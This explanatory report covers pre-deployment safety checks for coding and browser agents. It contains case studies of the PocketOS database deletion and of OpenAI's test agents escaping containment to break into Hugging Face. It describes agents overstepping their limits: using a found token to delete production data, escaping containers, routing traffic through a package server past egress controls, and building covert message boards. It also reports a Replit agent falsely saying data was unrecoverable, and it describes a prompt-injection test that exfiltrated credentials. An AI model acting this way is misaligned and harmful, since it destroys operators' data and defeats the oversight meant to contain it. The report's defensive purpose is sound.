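# Pre-deployment checks for coding and computer-use agents

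## Coding and computer-use agents and what operators check before using them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A coding agent writes and runs software, and a computer-use agent operates a desktop or web browser. An agent's operator is the organisation that configures it, gives it access and runs it. Before the agent starts, the operator has to establish which files and commands it may use, which parts of the internet it can reach, and which passwords and keys it could find. The operator also needs to know whether the restrictions on the agent work, and whether anyone would notice and stop it if it went wrong. A pre-deployment check is the set of tests and reviews used to answer these questions for a particular model with particular tools and access.

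### A bug fix, step by step

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. The harness makes an agent of it: this is the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools and carries out the model's actions. (In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, the same layer goes by the name of scaffolding. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, also counts among its functions keeping track of state and resuming work.)

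Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project's folder and types "fix the failing tests". The harness passes this sentence to the model along with the project's standing instructions. The model replies with a tool call, a request for the harness to take one action, in this case running the test suite. The harness runs the tests and returns the output to the model as text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model will then likely read the error messages, search for and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The loop continues if the tests still fail. Once they pass, the developer can inspect the edited files and keep or discard the changes. The agent will also commit the changes to the project's history if the developer asks.

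An agent's model chooses each action based on the result of the last one, and a chain can run to dozens of actions, so an operator can't review an agent line by line as it would an ordinary script. It can review what the agent is able to access. A coding agent on a developer's own machine has access to a great deal. Claude Code, for example, can run any terminal command that the developer could run. The harness saves a copy of each file before an edit, which makes edits easy to undo, but no such copy exists for a remote database or a live website.

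The permission mode determines whether a person sees a tool call before it runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer must approve each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a second model reviews most proposed actions and blocks the risky ones.

### Desktop and browser agents

A computer-use agent runs the same loop with different tools. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model requests a screenshot and responds to it with a mouse click or typing, often several actions at once. The operator's application carries out these actions in an environment the operator controls. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool for work that stays inside web pages, which reads and acts on the page directly and doesn't need a full desktop.

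Some controls are harder to apply to clicks than to shell commands. A rule can check the text of a shell command against a list before it runs, but a click is only a screen position, and its effect depends on what is there, which might be "Cancel" or "Pay now". Browser agents also spend much of their time reading pages that strangers wrote. Anthropic suggests running computer use in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and keeping account logins away from the model. This advice is sensible, but it limits the agent's usefulness, because much of what people want from a browser agent, such as booking, ordering and filling in expense forms, requires a login.

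### How widely and how independently people use them

Coding agents are now widely used. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, found that 90% used them at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. From the same survey, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that agents alone wrote about 47% of the average developer's code, and that around 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. The 47% is a rough figure because developers estimated their own shares by picking from ranges, and the three averages (all agent, some assistance, all by hand) add up to 112%. JetBrains sells coding agents itself, but other figures also indicate wide use. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects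 on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

Data on how much of this work runs without supervision is harder to find, and most of the detailed data comes from one vendor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That seems plausible, although interrupting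 the agent doesn't undo an action it has already finished.

The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved somehow, and only 0.8%, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), which is understandable, though the reverse would be safer. These figures are estimates, because one of Anthropic's own models classified the calls, mostly without access to the customer's wider system.

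In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. Government advice is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic's sample, however, already included agents deploying patches to production web applications.

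### Who is responsible for what

Up to three parties build and run a working agent. The model developer trains the model, which determines how well it follows instructions and how likely it is to act on planted ones. The tool vendor builds the harness, including its permission rules and default settings. The operator chooses the model and tools, connects them to its own systems, provides credentials and runs the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice along similar lines, addressing design guidance to agent developers and guidance on deployment and operation to vendors and operators.

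One company can hold more than one of these roles. Anthropic is both model developer and vendor for Claude Code, and a firm that writes its own harness around a rented model is its own vendor. The operator's duties don't shrink much in either case. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an agent as four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) and points out that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model. The developer never sees the operator's network, and the vendor doesn't know which keys are in the operator's project folder, so only the operator can check all four layers together.

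An operator has to take some things on trust, above all what happened in training. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the industry what documentation model developers should pass on so that downstream companies could judge the security of their agents.

### Three sources of harm

The agent can simply get the job wrong. It misreads a request, or runs a clean-up command in the wrong folder. Long sessions bring a version of this that is easy to overlook. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. If "don't touch the production database" was one of them, the agent carries on without it. (Anthropic's remedy is to put lasting rules in the project's instruction file.)

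An attacker can also misuse the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a README, the file of notes that accompanies a software project, containing unusual instructions that shape what Claude Code does. The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's systems, only to something the agent will read. Researchers test for this weakness by planting such text themselves.

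Finally, an agent may do something that neither its operator nor any attacker asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, calls such actions "uninstructed". The term excludes prompt injection, because an agent that obeys planted text is following instructions, though not its operator's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require reboots. In a far larger case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This happened during a laboratory evaluation, so it is evidence of what agents can do, but we can infer little from it about how often a company's coding agent does anything similar.

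Mistakes and uninstructed actions can overlap. An agent that deletes the wrong database has done something its operator never directed, and the US agencies' definition would cover the deletion if it was significant and compromised a policy or a control. Roughly, an agent makes a mistake when it fails at its task and takes an uninstructed action when it goes beyond the task, which even a highly competent agent may do.

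The distinction between containment failures and authority failures matters more for choosing controls. An agent gets past a technical barrier in a containment failure, whereas in an authority failure it uses access it already has to do something nobody authorised. For example, a coding agent used a working token to delete production data at the software company PocketOS.

### Five practices

Permission scoping applies the principle of least privilege by giving the agent only the access its task needs. For a coding agent, the operator decides which folders it may write to, which commands run freely, which need approval and which never run. This helps against all three sources of harm because it limits the damage whatever the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An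 insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Egress is network traffic leaving the agent's environment. Operators usually limit it with an allowlist, which blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. Egress limits help mostly against planted instructions and uninstructed action. For example, if a malicious file contains instructions to send customer data to an outside server, the data can't leave if the network blocks the connection. The limits do little to stop an agent from damaging files within its own environment, and the agent can still send data to any destination on the allowlist.

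Credential handling concerns the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use a system. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose some of these. A credential broker is a stronger arrangement. This separate service uses the credential on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees it. Planted text then can't get the agent to reveal the key, and an agent that strays from its task won't come across it. The broker protects less well against mistakes. If the key can delete a database, the agent can still request the deletion by mistake, so the operator also has to limit what the key allows.

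Sandbox escape testing checks whether a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent's code, actually keeps that code away from the host machine and other systems. Sandboxes vary in strength. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let code out, while a virtual machine runs its own core. The tests matter most for uninstructed action and for hostile code that the agent runs because of planted text. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. AI systems should do this only where a stray action couldn't harm anything critical. Passing these tests doesn't protect against an authority failure, because an agent with a valid key to the production database can reach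 it without escaping the sandbox.

Monitoring is watching an agent's actions, network traffic or written reasoning to detect and stop unwanted activity. It can in principle cover all three sources of harm, but agents can work faster than people can follow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents' logs are long and repetitive, which makes important events hard to find. When a mistake takes seconds and can't be undone, monitoring may only record it. An operator therefore has to check the means of stopping the agent as well as the means of detecting unwanted activity, and make sure that the agent can't alter the logs.

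### Why a check expires

Operators check a whole configuration, which includes the model, its harness, tools, credentials and network routes. A new model can invalidate the results even if nothing else changes. Anthropic acknowledges that agents' abilities can shift in a single model generation, and a new model may find a flaw in a sandbox that contained the old one. A new tool can also invalidate the results. If an agent that reads web pages is given an email account, instructions planted in a page could make it email data out, a route the original tests never covered.

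Problems with access tend to emerge more slowly. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad rights over finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those rights only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend evaluating agents as their models, tools and access change, and expanding their access in stages.

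It is an open question how much an earlier test result still applies after the agent or its deployment changes. In its January notice, NIST asked how much the effectiveness of controls varies with the model, scaffolding, tools and method of deployment. Until that is known, operators have little choice but to test again after a change. Even when nothing has changed, a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts and may behave differently when it is being evaluated.

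A software update can change how an agent's actions are approved without any decision by the operator. When Anthropic gathered its figures on autonomy, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where automatic review replaces those requests. Earlier versions did this only on certain subscription plans. A company that approved the tool on the understanding that a person would confirm every shell command could lose that control in a routine update, unless it had fixed the mode in its own settings.

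## The PocketOS deletion: what a token allows and where it is kept

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and other rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. This authority failure involved no attacker. It happened during ordinary commercial work rather than a laboratory evaluation, so other operators can apply its lessons fairly directly.

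PocketOS was the operator, Cursor supplied the harness, Anthropic supplied the model (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway, a cloud hosting company, ran the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline the day after the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both writers had interests at stake. Crane was writing in the middle of the crisis and had already contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's products for agents.

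### From a staging task to a lost database

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. A volume is the unit of disk storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data.

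The agent needed a token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear, but the token also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. This deleted the volume, which held production data, and its backups at the same time. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

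Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive in a public post on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. By then it was Saturday, and rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

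On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces the message and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, but that seems to be the time that had passed when Crane wrote. By then PocketOS's customers were working again, but without three months of records, which took about three days to come back.

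Four weaknesses around the agent made the damage so large. The token had wider powers than its purpose required, the agent could read the file that held it, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, and the deletion also removed the backups.

### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about the token. According to Crane, every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had several levels of access and that this token was "account scoped", the widest of them. The options in Railway's *Public API*, the company's current documentation, and in its guidance on authentication are these:

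| Credential | What it reaches | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | None beyond the user's own rights |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | None described |
| Project token | One environment within one project | None described |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin level, never above the user's own role |

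(OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person grant an application limited access by clicking through a consent screen, without handing over a password or key.)

An operator can limit a permission by environment, resource or action. A limit by environment separates staging from production. A limit by resource confines the agent to a particular project, database or folder. A limit by action allows some operations, such as reading data or adding a domain, and blocks others, such as deleting. Railway offered limits by environment and by resource, although Crane said it did not. Crane was right that Railway offered no limits by action, at least for the tokens that customers create in its dashboard.

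The agent was working in staging, and a token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS used the token the agent found to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service. A project token for that job would have had to cover production, and as far as the documentation shows, it could still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", which is true for the agent's task but probably not for the token's original purpose.

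PocketOS could mostly have found out beforehand how much the token could do. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* warned that a token made outside a team had access to all the user's resources. An operator who read that page would have known to treat such a token as a master key. But Railway could have made this much easier to see. Crane complains that nothing warned PocketOS when it created the token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway (2026) had described the difficulty in January, three months before the deletion, when it introduced its OAuth login. Until then, it wrote, users who connected other platforms had to make a key by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

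PocketOS could have discovered that its token allowed more than it needed and reduced that access, but only Railway could offer a token limited to managing domains. Railway promised to review how it presents the choice of token. As of December 2026, its documentation still doesn't describe a dashboard token that can be restricted to specific actions.

An operator who tests which requests Railway refuses for a token could overestimate the token's permissions. Railway returns the same status code for denied and successful requests and puts the refusal in the body of the reply, so a script that checks only the status code would count denied requests as allowed.

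### Why written rules did not stop the agent

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent safety rules. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the action, but this one fits the other facts.

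In its reply, the agent quoted one of the rules, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is the tool developers use to record versions of their code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the agent's deletion of a storage volume at a hosting company. A human engineer would have seen that the same concern applied, but the agent made that comparison only after the data was gone.

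A better-worded rule might not have helped. If the agent did take the volume for a staging one, even a rule against deleting production data would have seemed irrelevant to it. A written rule works only if the agent recognises when it applies. A token that works only in staging would prevent the deletion even if the agent made this mistake, because Railway's system would refuse the request.

Rules like these influence the model's next action but don't control it. Crane concludes that system prompts (the standing instructions a harness gives a model) are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests. That seems right, though enforcement in software can fail too. Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more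 commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading.

Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS required a person to approve commands, so the case is poor evidence for or against approval prompts.

### Where the token was

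The agent could use the token only because it could read the file. PocketOS was responsible for finding this weakness, and it was the easiest to fix, since an operator can search the folders an agent will see for tokens before the agent starts. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token there had it known what the token could do. That is understandable, but it means the company's safety depended on its judgement of one token.

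Keeping keys out of files is hard because ordinary tools put them there. Railway recommends in its instructions for agents that a coding agent on the user's machine use the company's command-line program, whose login command saves a session on that machine. Railway also tells agents never to write a token into source code or print one back to the user. This is good advice, but like other written rules, it works only if the agent follows it.

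Short-lived tokens reduce the harm from a forgotten copy. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour, so a copy left in a file overnight would be useless. Expiry offers much less protection if an agent finds a fresh token, since the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Applications can also request a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login, but the operator then has a longer-lived credential to protect.

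An audience-restricted token names the service that should accept it, and any other service that checks the name will refuse it. This helps when, for example, a program that receives a token for one service tries to use it at another. It wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent took a Railway token and used it at Railway.

Operators can also give the agent its own identity, so that they can grant it fewer rights than the developer has, tell the two apart in the logs, and cut off the agent without locking out the developer. A shared credential, like the one OpenAI's agents used in the July 2026 incident, allows none of this. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and link their actions to the person who delegated the work. The paper proposed a project and did not set requirements.

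The PocketOS agent needed less authority than its user. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study from the data-security vendor Cyera, recommend only that an agent never have more authority than the person it represents. That advice is too weak, because the PocketOS agent already met it. Its token came from the company's own account, and the company was entitled to delete its own database.

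A credential broker goes further and takes the key away from the agent altogether. Suppose PocketOS had kept its domain token in one. It would have worked like this:

1. PocketOS stores the token in the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, and sets rules for what each agent may request.
2. The agent starts work with no Railway token, only a short-lived proof of its own identity.
3. When the agent wants to add a domain, its harness sends the request to the broker.
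4. The broker checks which agent is asking and compares the request with the rules.
5. If the rules allow it, the broker attaches the real token and forwards the request to Railway. Otherwise it refuses.
6. The broker records the request and returns Railway's answer to the agent, without the token.

If its rules had permitted only changes to domains, this broker would have refused to delete the volume. It would in effect have limited which actions the token could perform, which Railway's tokens don't do themselves. Such rules have to be based on the contents of each request, because all requests to Railway's public API go to the same web address, whether they add a domain or destroy a database. A broker that simply attached the token to anything addressed to Railway would have hidden the token from the agent but still forwarded the request to delete the volume. An allowlist of network destinations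 would also have allowed the deletion request, because it checks only the address.

Even a well-configured broker can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has. An agent with permission to add and remove domains could remove the one that PocketOS's customers use and take the service offline. A broker also doesn't protect other copies of the token. If PocketOS had set up a broker but left the original token in its file, the agent could still have used that token directly.

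Railway's own service for agents has some of the same features. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, the tokens are short-lived, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. The fixed set stops the agent from inventing new kinds of request, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab's claim that these features make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

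### Immediate deletion and backups in the same place

Railway had already introduced a safeguard against accidental deletion in August 2025, which let customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours (Railway, 2025). But it applied only to deletions through the dashboard, the website where people manage their services. A request through the API still destroyed the volume immediately. After the incident, a customer asked about this on Railway's forum (sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*), and a reply apparently from Railway's staff confirmed the gap.

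PocketOS could hardly have found this weakness by reading, because a customer who saw the 2025 announcement would reasonably have assumed that it covered every way of deleting a volume. To find out, PocketOS would have had to delete a test volume through the API or ask Railway. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, a security trade press article, suggests asking every vendor where in its system the safety checks do not apply. This is a good question because agents tend to use the routes that vendors built for scripts. Only Railway could close the gap, and it did within a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours.

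Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message or an email to a person, but Railway chose a delay. Abdelwahab doesn't discuss that choice, but he does explain that automated deployment scripts rely on the API to act on any authenticated request. A compulsory confirmation would interrupt all of those scripts, while a delayed deletion lets them run and still keeps the data. The delay is probably the better choice for most companies, but it doesn't prevent the outage, and someone has to notice the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes. A company that lost a volume on a Friday afternoon and found out on Monday morning would be too late to recover it.

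The delay also has gaps. In May, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. According to the reply, the 48 hours applied to a deleted volume, but apparently not to one that the customer had wiped and kept. Railway also has a feature called Guardrails that lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members of a workspace. When Abdelwahab described it just after the incident, its only two policies were about exposing services to the public internet, not about deletion.

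The two accounts of the backups differ but may both be true. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed everything. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the API deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The data presumably came back from the offsite copies. But an operator can't plan around such backups, because PocketOS couldn't see them or restore from them, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups too.

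Before the incident, Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's *Backups* still lists this under "Caveats". PocketOS could therefore have found the weakness in advance and largely fixed it on its own by keeping a copy that the agent's credentials couldn't reach. It was able to reopen only because it had an older copy, which was three months out of date.

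Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, describes three kinds of backup for Postgres, a common type of database. Volume backups are periodic snapshots. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous record of changes, so the operator can restore the database to the minute before a mistake. A logical dump is a full export that the operator makes and can store anywhere. According to the guide, only dumps stored offsite survive the deletion of a volume or project. It also recommends a restore drill, in which the operator loads the dump into a scratch database, compares its row counts with production, and records how long the restore took and how old the dump was. If PocketOS had run this drill in April, it would have found that its dump was three months old.

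The guide mentions outside storage as an alternative, but its worked example stores the dumps in a Railway storage bucket inside the customer's own project. A token with power over the whole account could presumably delete that bucket as well as the database. SecureWorld's advice to use separate storage, ideally with a separate account or vendor, is safer for anyone who runs agents.

### How typical the case is

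The best-known precedent is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database. It then told him that the data couldn't be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. In both this case and PocketOS, a written instruction failed to stop the agent, and an agent doing development work could access production data. But the Replit agent didn't need to find a token, because the platform had already connected it to the database. Models and products have changed a great deal since then, so the case is weak evidence of how often today's agents do this.

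More recent models still delete the wrong things. In September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's Windows machine in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data and had to rebuild a testing environment as part of the work (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). The environment contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files behind them. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, gives the exact count as 48,218 and traces the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written. All of these details come from the developer's own account.

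That incident involved no token or hosting company, so nothing in this section about scopes or brokers would have prevented it. But as in the PocketOS deletion, the agent mistook live data for test data, and the backup was in the same place as the original. The developer might have recovered the project from its Git history, but the deletion damaged the local copy and there was no remote one. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* had reported a similar mistake, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

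The credential leaks reported in November 2026 are closer to the other half of the PocketOS case, in which the token was kept in the wrong place. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep passwords there to avoid writing them into files, so an operator who searches only the project folder for keys would miss them. The article is tagged with a product of NordLayer, a security vendor, so the material may come from a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

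Cyera's collection is the largest attempt to count such cases, and it also comes from a vendor. Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 public reports between September 2023 and May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved. The largest group of severe cases, 65, involved deleted data or code. Almost all of these, they write, involved a coding agent that had access to a command line or code repository and no confirmation step for destructive commands. Other cases involved the same kind of authority failure but no deleted data. One user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole balance of about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from one of the user's accounts to another.

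The collection is good evidence that PocketOS wasn't a freak event, but its numbers can't support much more than that. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, followed by manual review, and they acknowledge that the sample leans towards dramatic public cases. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The text gives 65 deletions and the chart 69. A month after Crane announced that the data had been recovered, Halamish and Tokarev also stated, in an earlier version of the article, that PocketOS had permanently lost some data.

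They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they put down to agents having more freedom to act unattended. That may be part of the reason, but many more people were also using coding agents by then, and the press was paying more attention. Without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can tell from these figures whether any one agent had become more dangerous.

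In these deletions, an agent with legitimate access destroys something nobody told it to destroy, usually because it has misjudged what it is looking at. It is less common for the agent to use a token it happened to find, as it did at PocketOS. An operator with limited time would therefore do well to start with a recent, tested backup that the agent can't reach. That would have helped both PocketOS and the developer who lost 48,000 files, while a narrower token would have helped only PocketOS. Backups don't help when a password leaks, and the operator then has to replace the password and find out who used it in the meantime.

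## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a package server as the only way out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this was mainly a containment failure. The most important barrier was the limit on outbound network connections. OpenAI had allowed the agents only one, to an internal server for installing software, and they escaped through it.

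OpenAI was the model developer, the vendor and the operator, and it ran the test with many of its usual safeguards switched off, which limits what we can learn from the incident about ordinary deployments. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. The research organisation METR published a separate account on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading.

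### How egress limits work

The strictest egress limit is default denial, which blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. Claude Code's sandbox works this way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but also asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had little reason to refuse because the request came from the user, but blocking the connection would have stopped the transfer.

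Few coding agents can work without network access, because most software depends on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries. Operators therefore add an allowlist, a list of domains the agent may reach. *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, lists four network settings that the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offered in 2025: off, full access, a custom list of domains, and a preset for common dependencies.

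A proxy often enforces the list. This server sits between the agent and the internet and either forwards or refuses each request. A simple proxy checks only the destination, not what the agent is sending or whose account it is using.

A package mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of packages, and the agent downloads from it instead of from the public registry. If the mirror lacks a package, it fetches that package from the registry and stores a copy. The mirror therefore has an internet connection, even though the agent has none of its own.

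### The intended design

OpenAI ran each agent's code in a separate container and set the network rules independently of the container. Depending on the work, some agents had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI also hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, and gave many workloads the same credential for it.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its only network access was for installing packages. This design was conventional, and better than letting containers contact public registries directly. But it depended on Artifactory fetching only packages and on the agents that shared it remaining unaware of each other, and neither condition held.

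### From May to July

The first signs came in training runs, before the hacking test. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, stuck on a task that needed a missing protein database, realised that such a file could carry a message and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding these notes and adding their own.

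The separation between agents failed first. This took no hacking, because the agents wrote their notes with the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

On 26 May, agents got past the network boundary by using a flaw in Artifactory to make it send internet requests for them. They relied partly on information from the message board. One month later, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator rights over the server. Their activity grew so heavy that Artifactory stopped working on 4 July.

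OpenAI investigated the outage, found the administrator break-in and fixed what it had found. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and narrowed the kinds of request that agents could make. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The people leading the response didn't yet understand why the board mattered, although a team inside OpenAI had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May. After the repairs, agents could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet.

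The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again. Later that day they started a new message board, this time by creating folders on the server and using the folder names as messages. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they could create these folders without logging in, so removing the credential had not closed the channel.

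On 9 July an agent broke out of its container and took full control of the virtual machine around it. A second agent independently did the same and then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent got around them by going through Artifactory, the package server.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle datasets for the site), download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. Some agents worked from an application they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on its platform.

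Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published a notice three days later, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and California has since sued the company.

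### Why a permitted service becomes part of the boundary

A rule that lets an agent contact only one server limits the agent to whatever that server can do for it. Artifactory needed internet access only to fetch packages, but its connection could also carry requests to other places. Once agents could control those requests, they could reach nearly everything the server could, so a flaw in Artifactory was effectively a flaw in OpenAI's network boundary.

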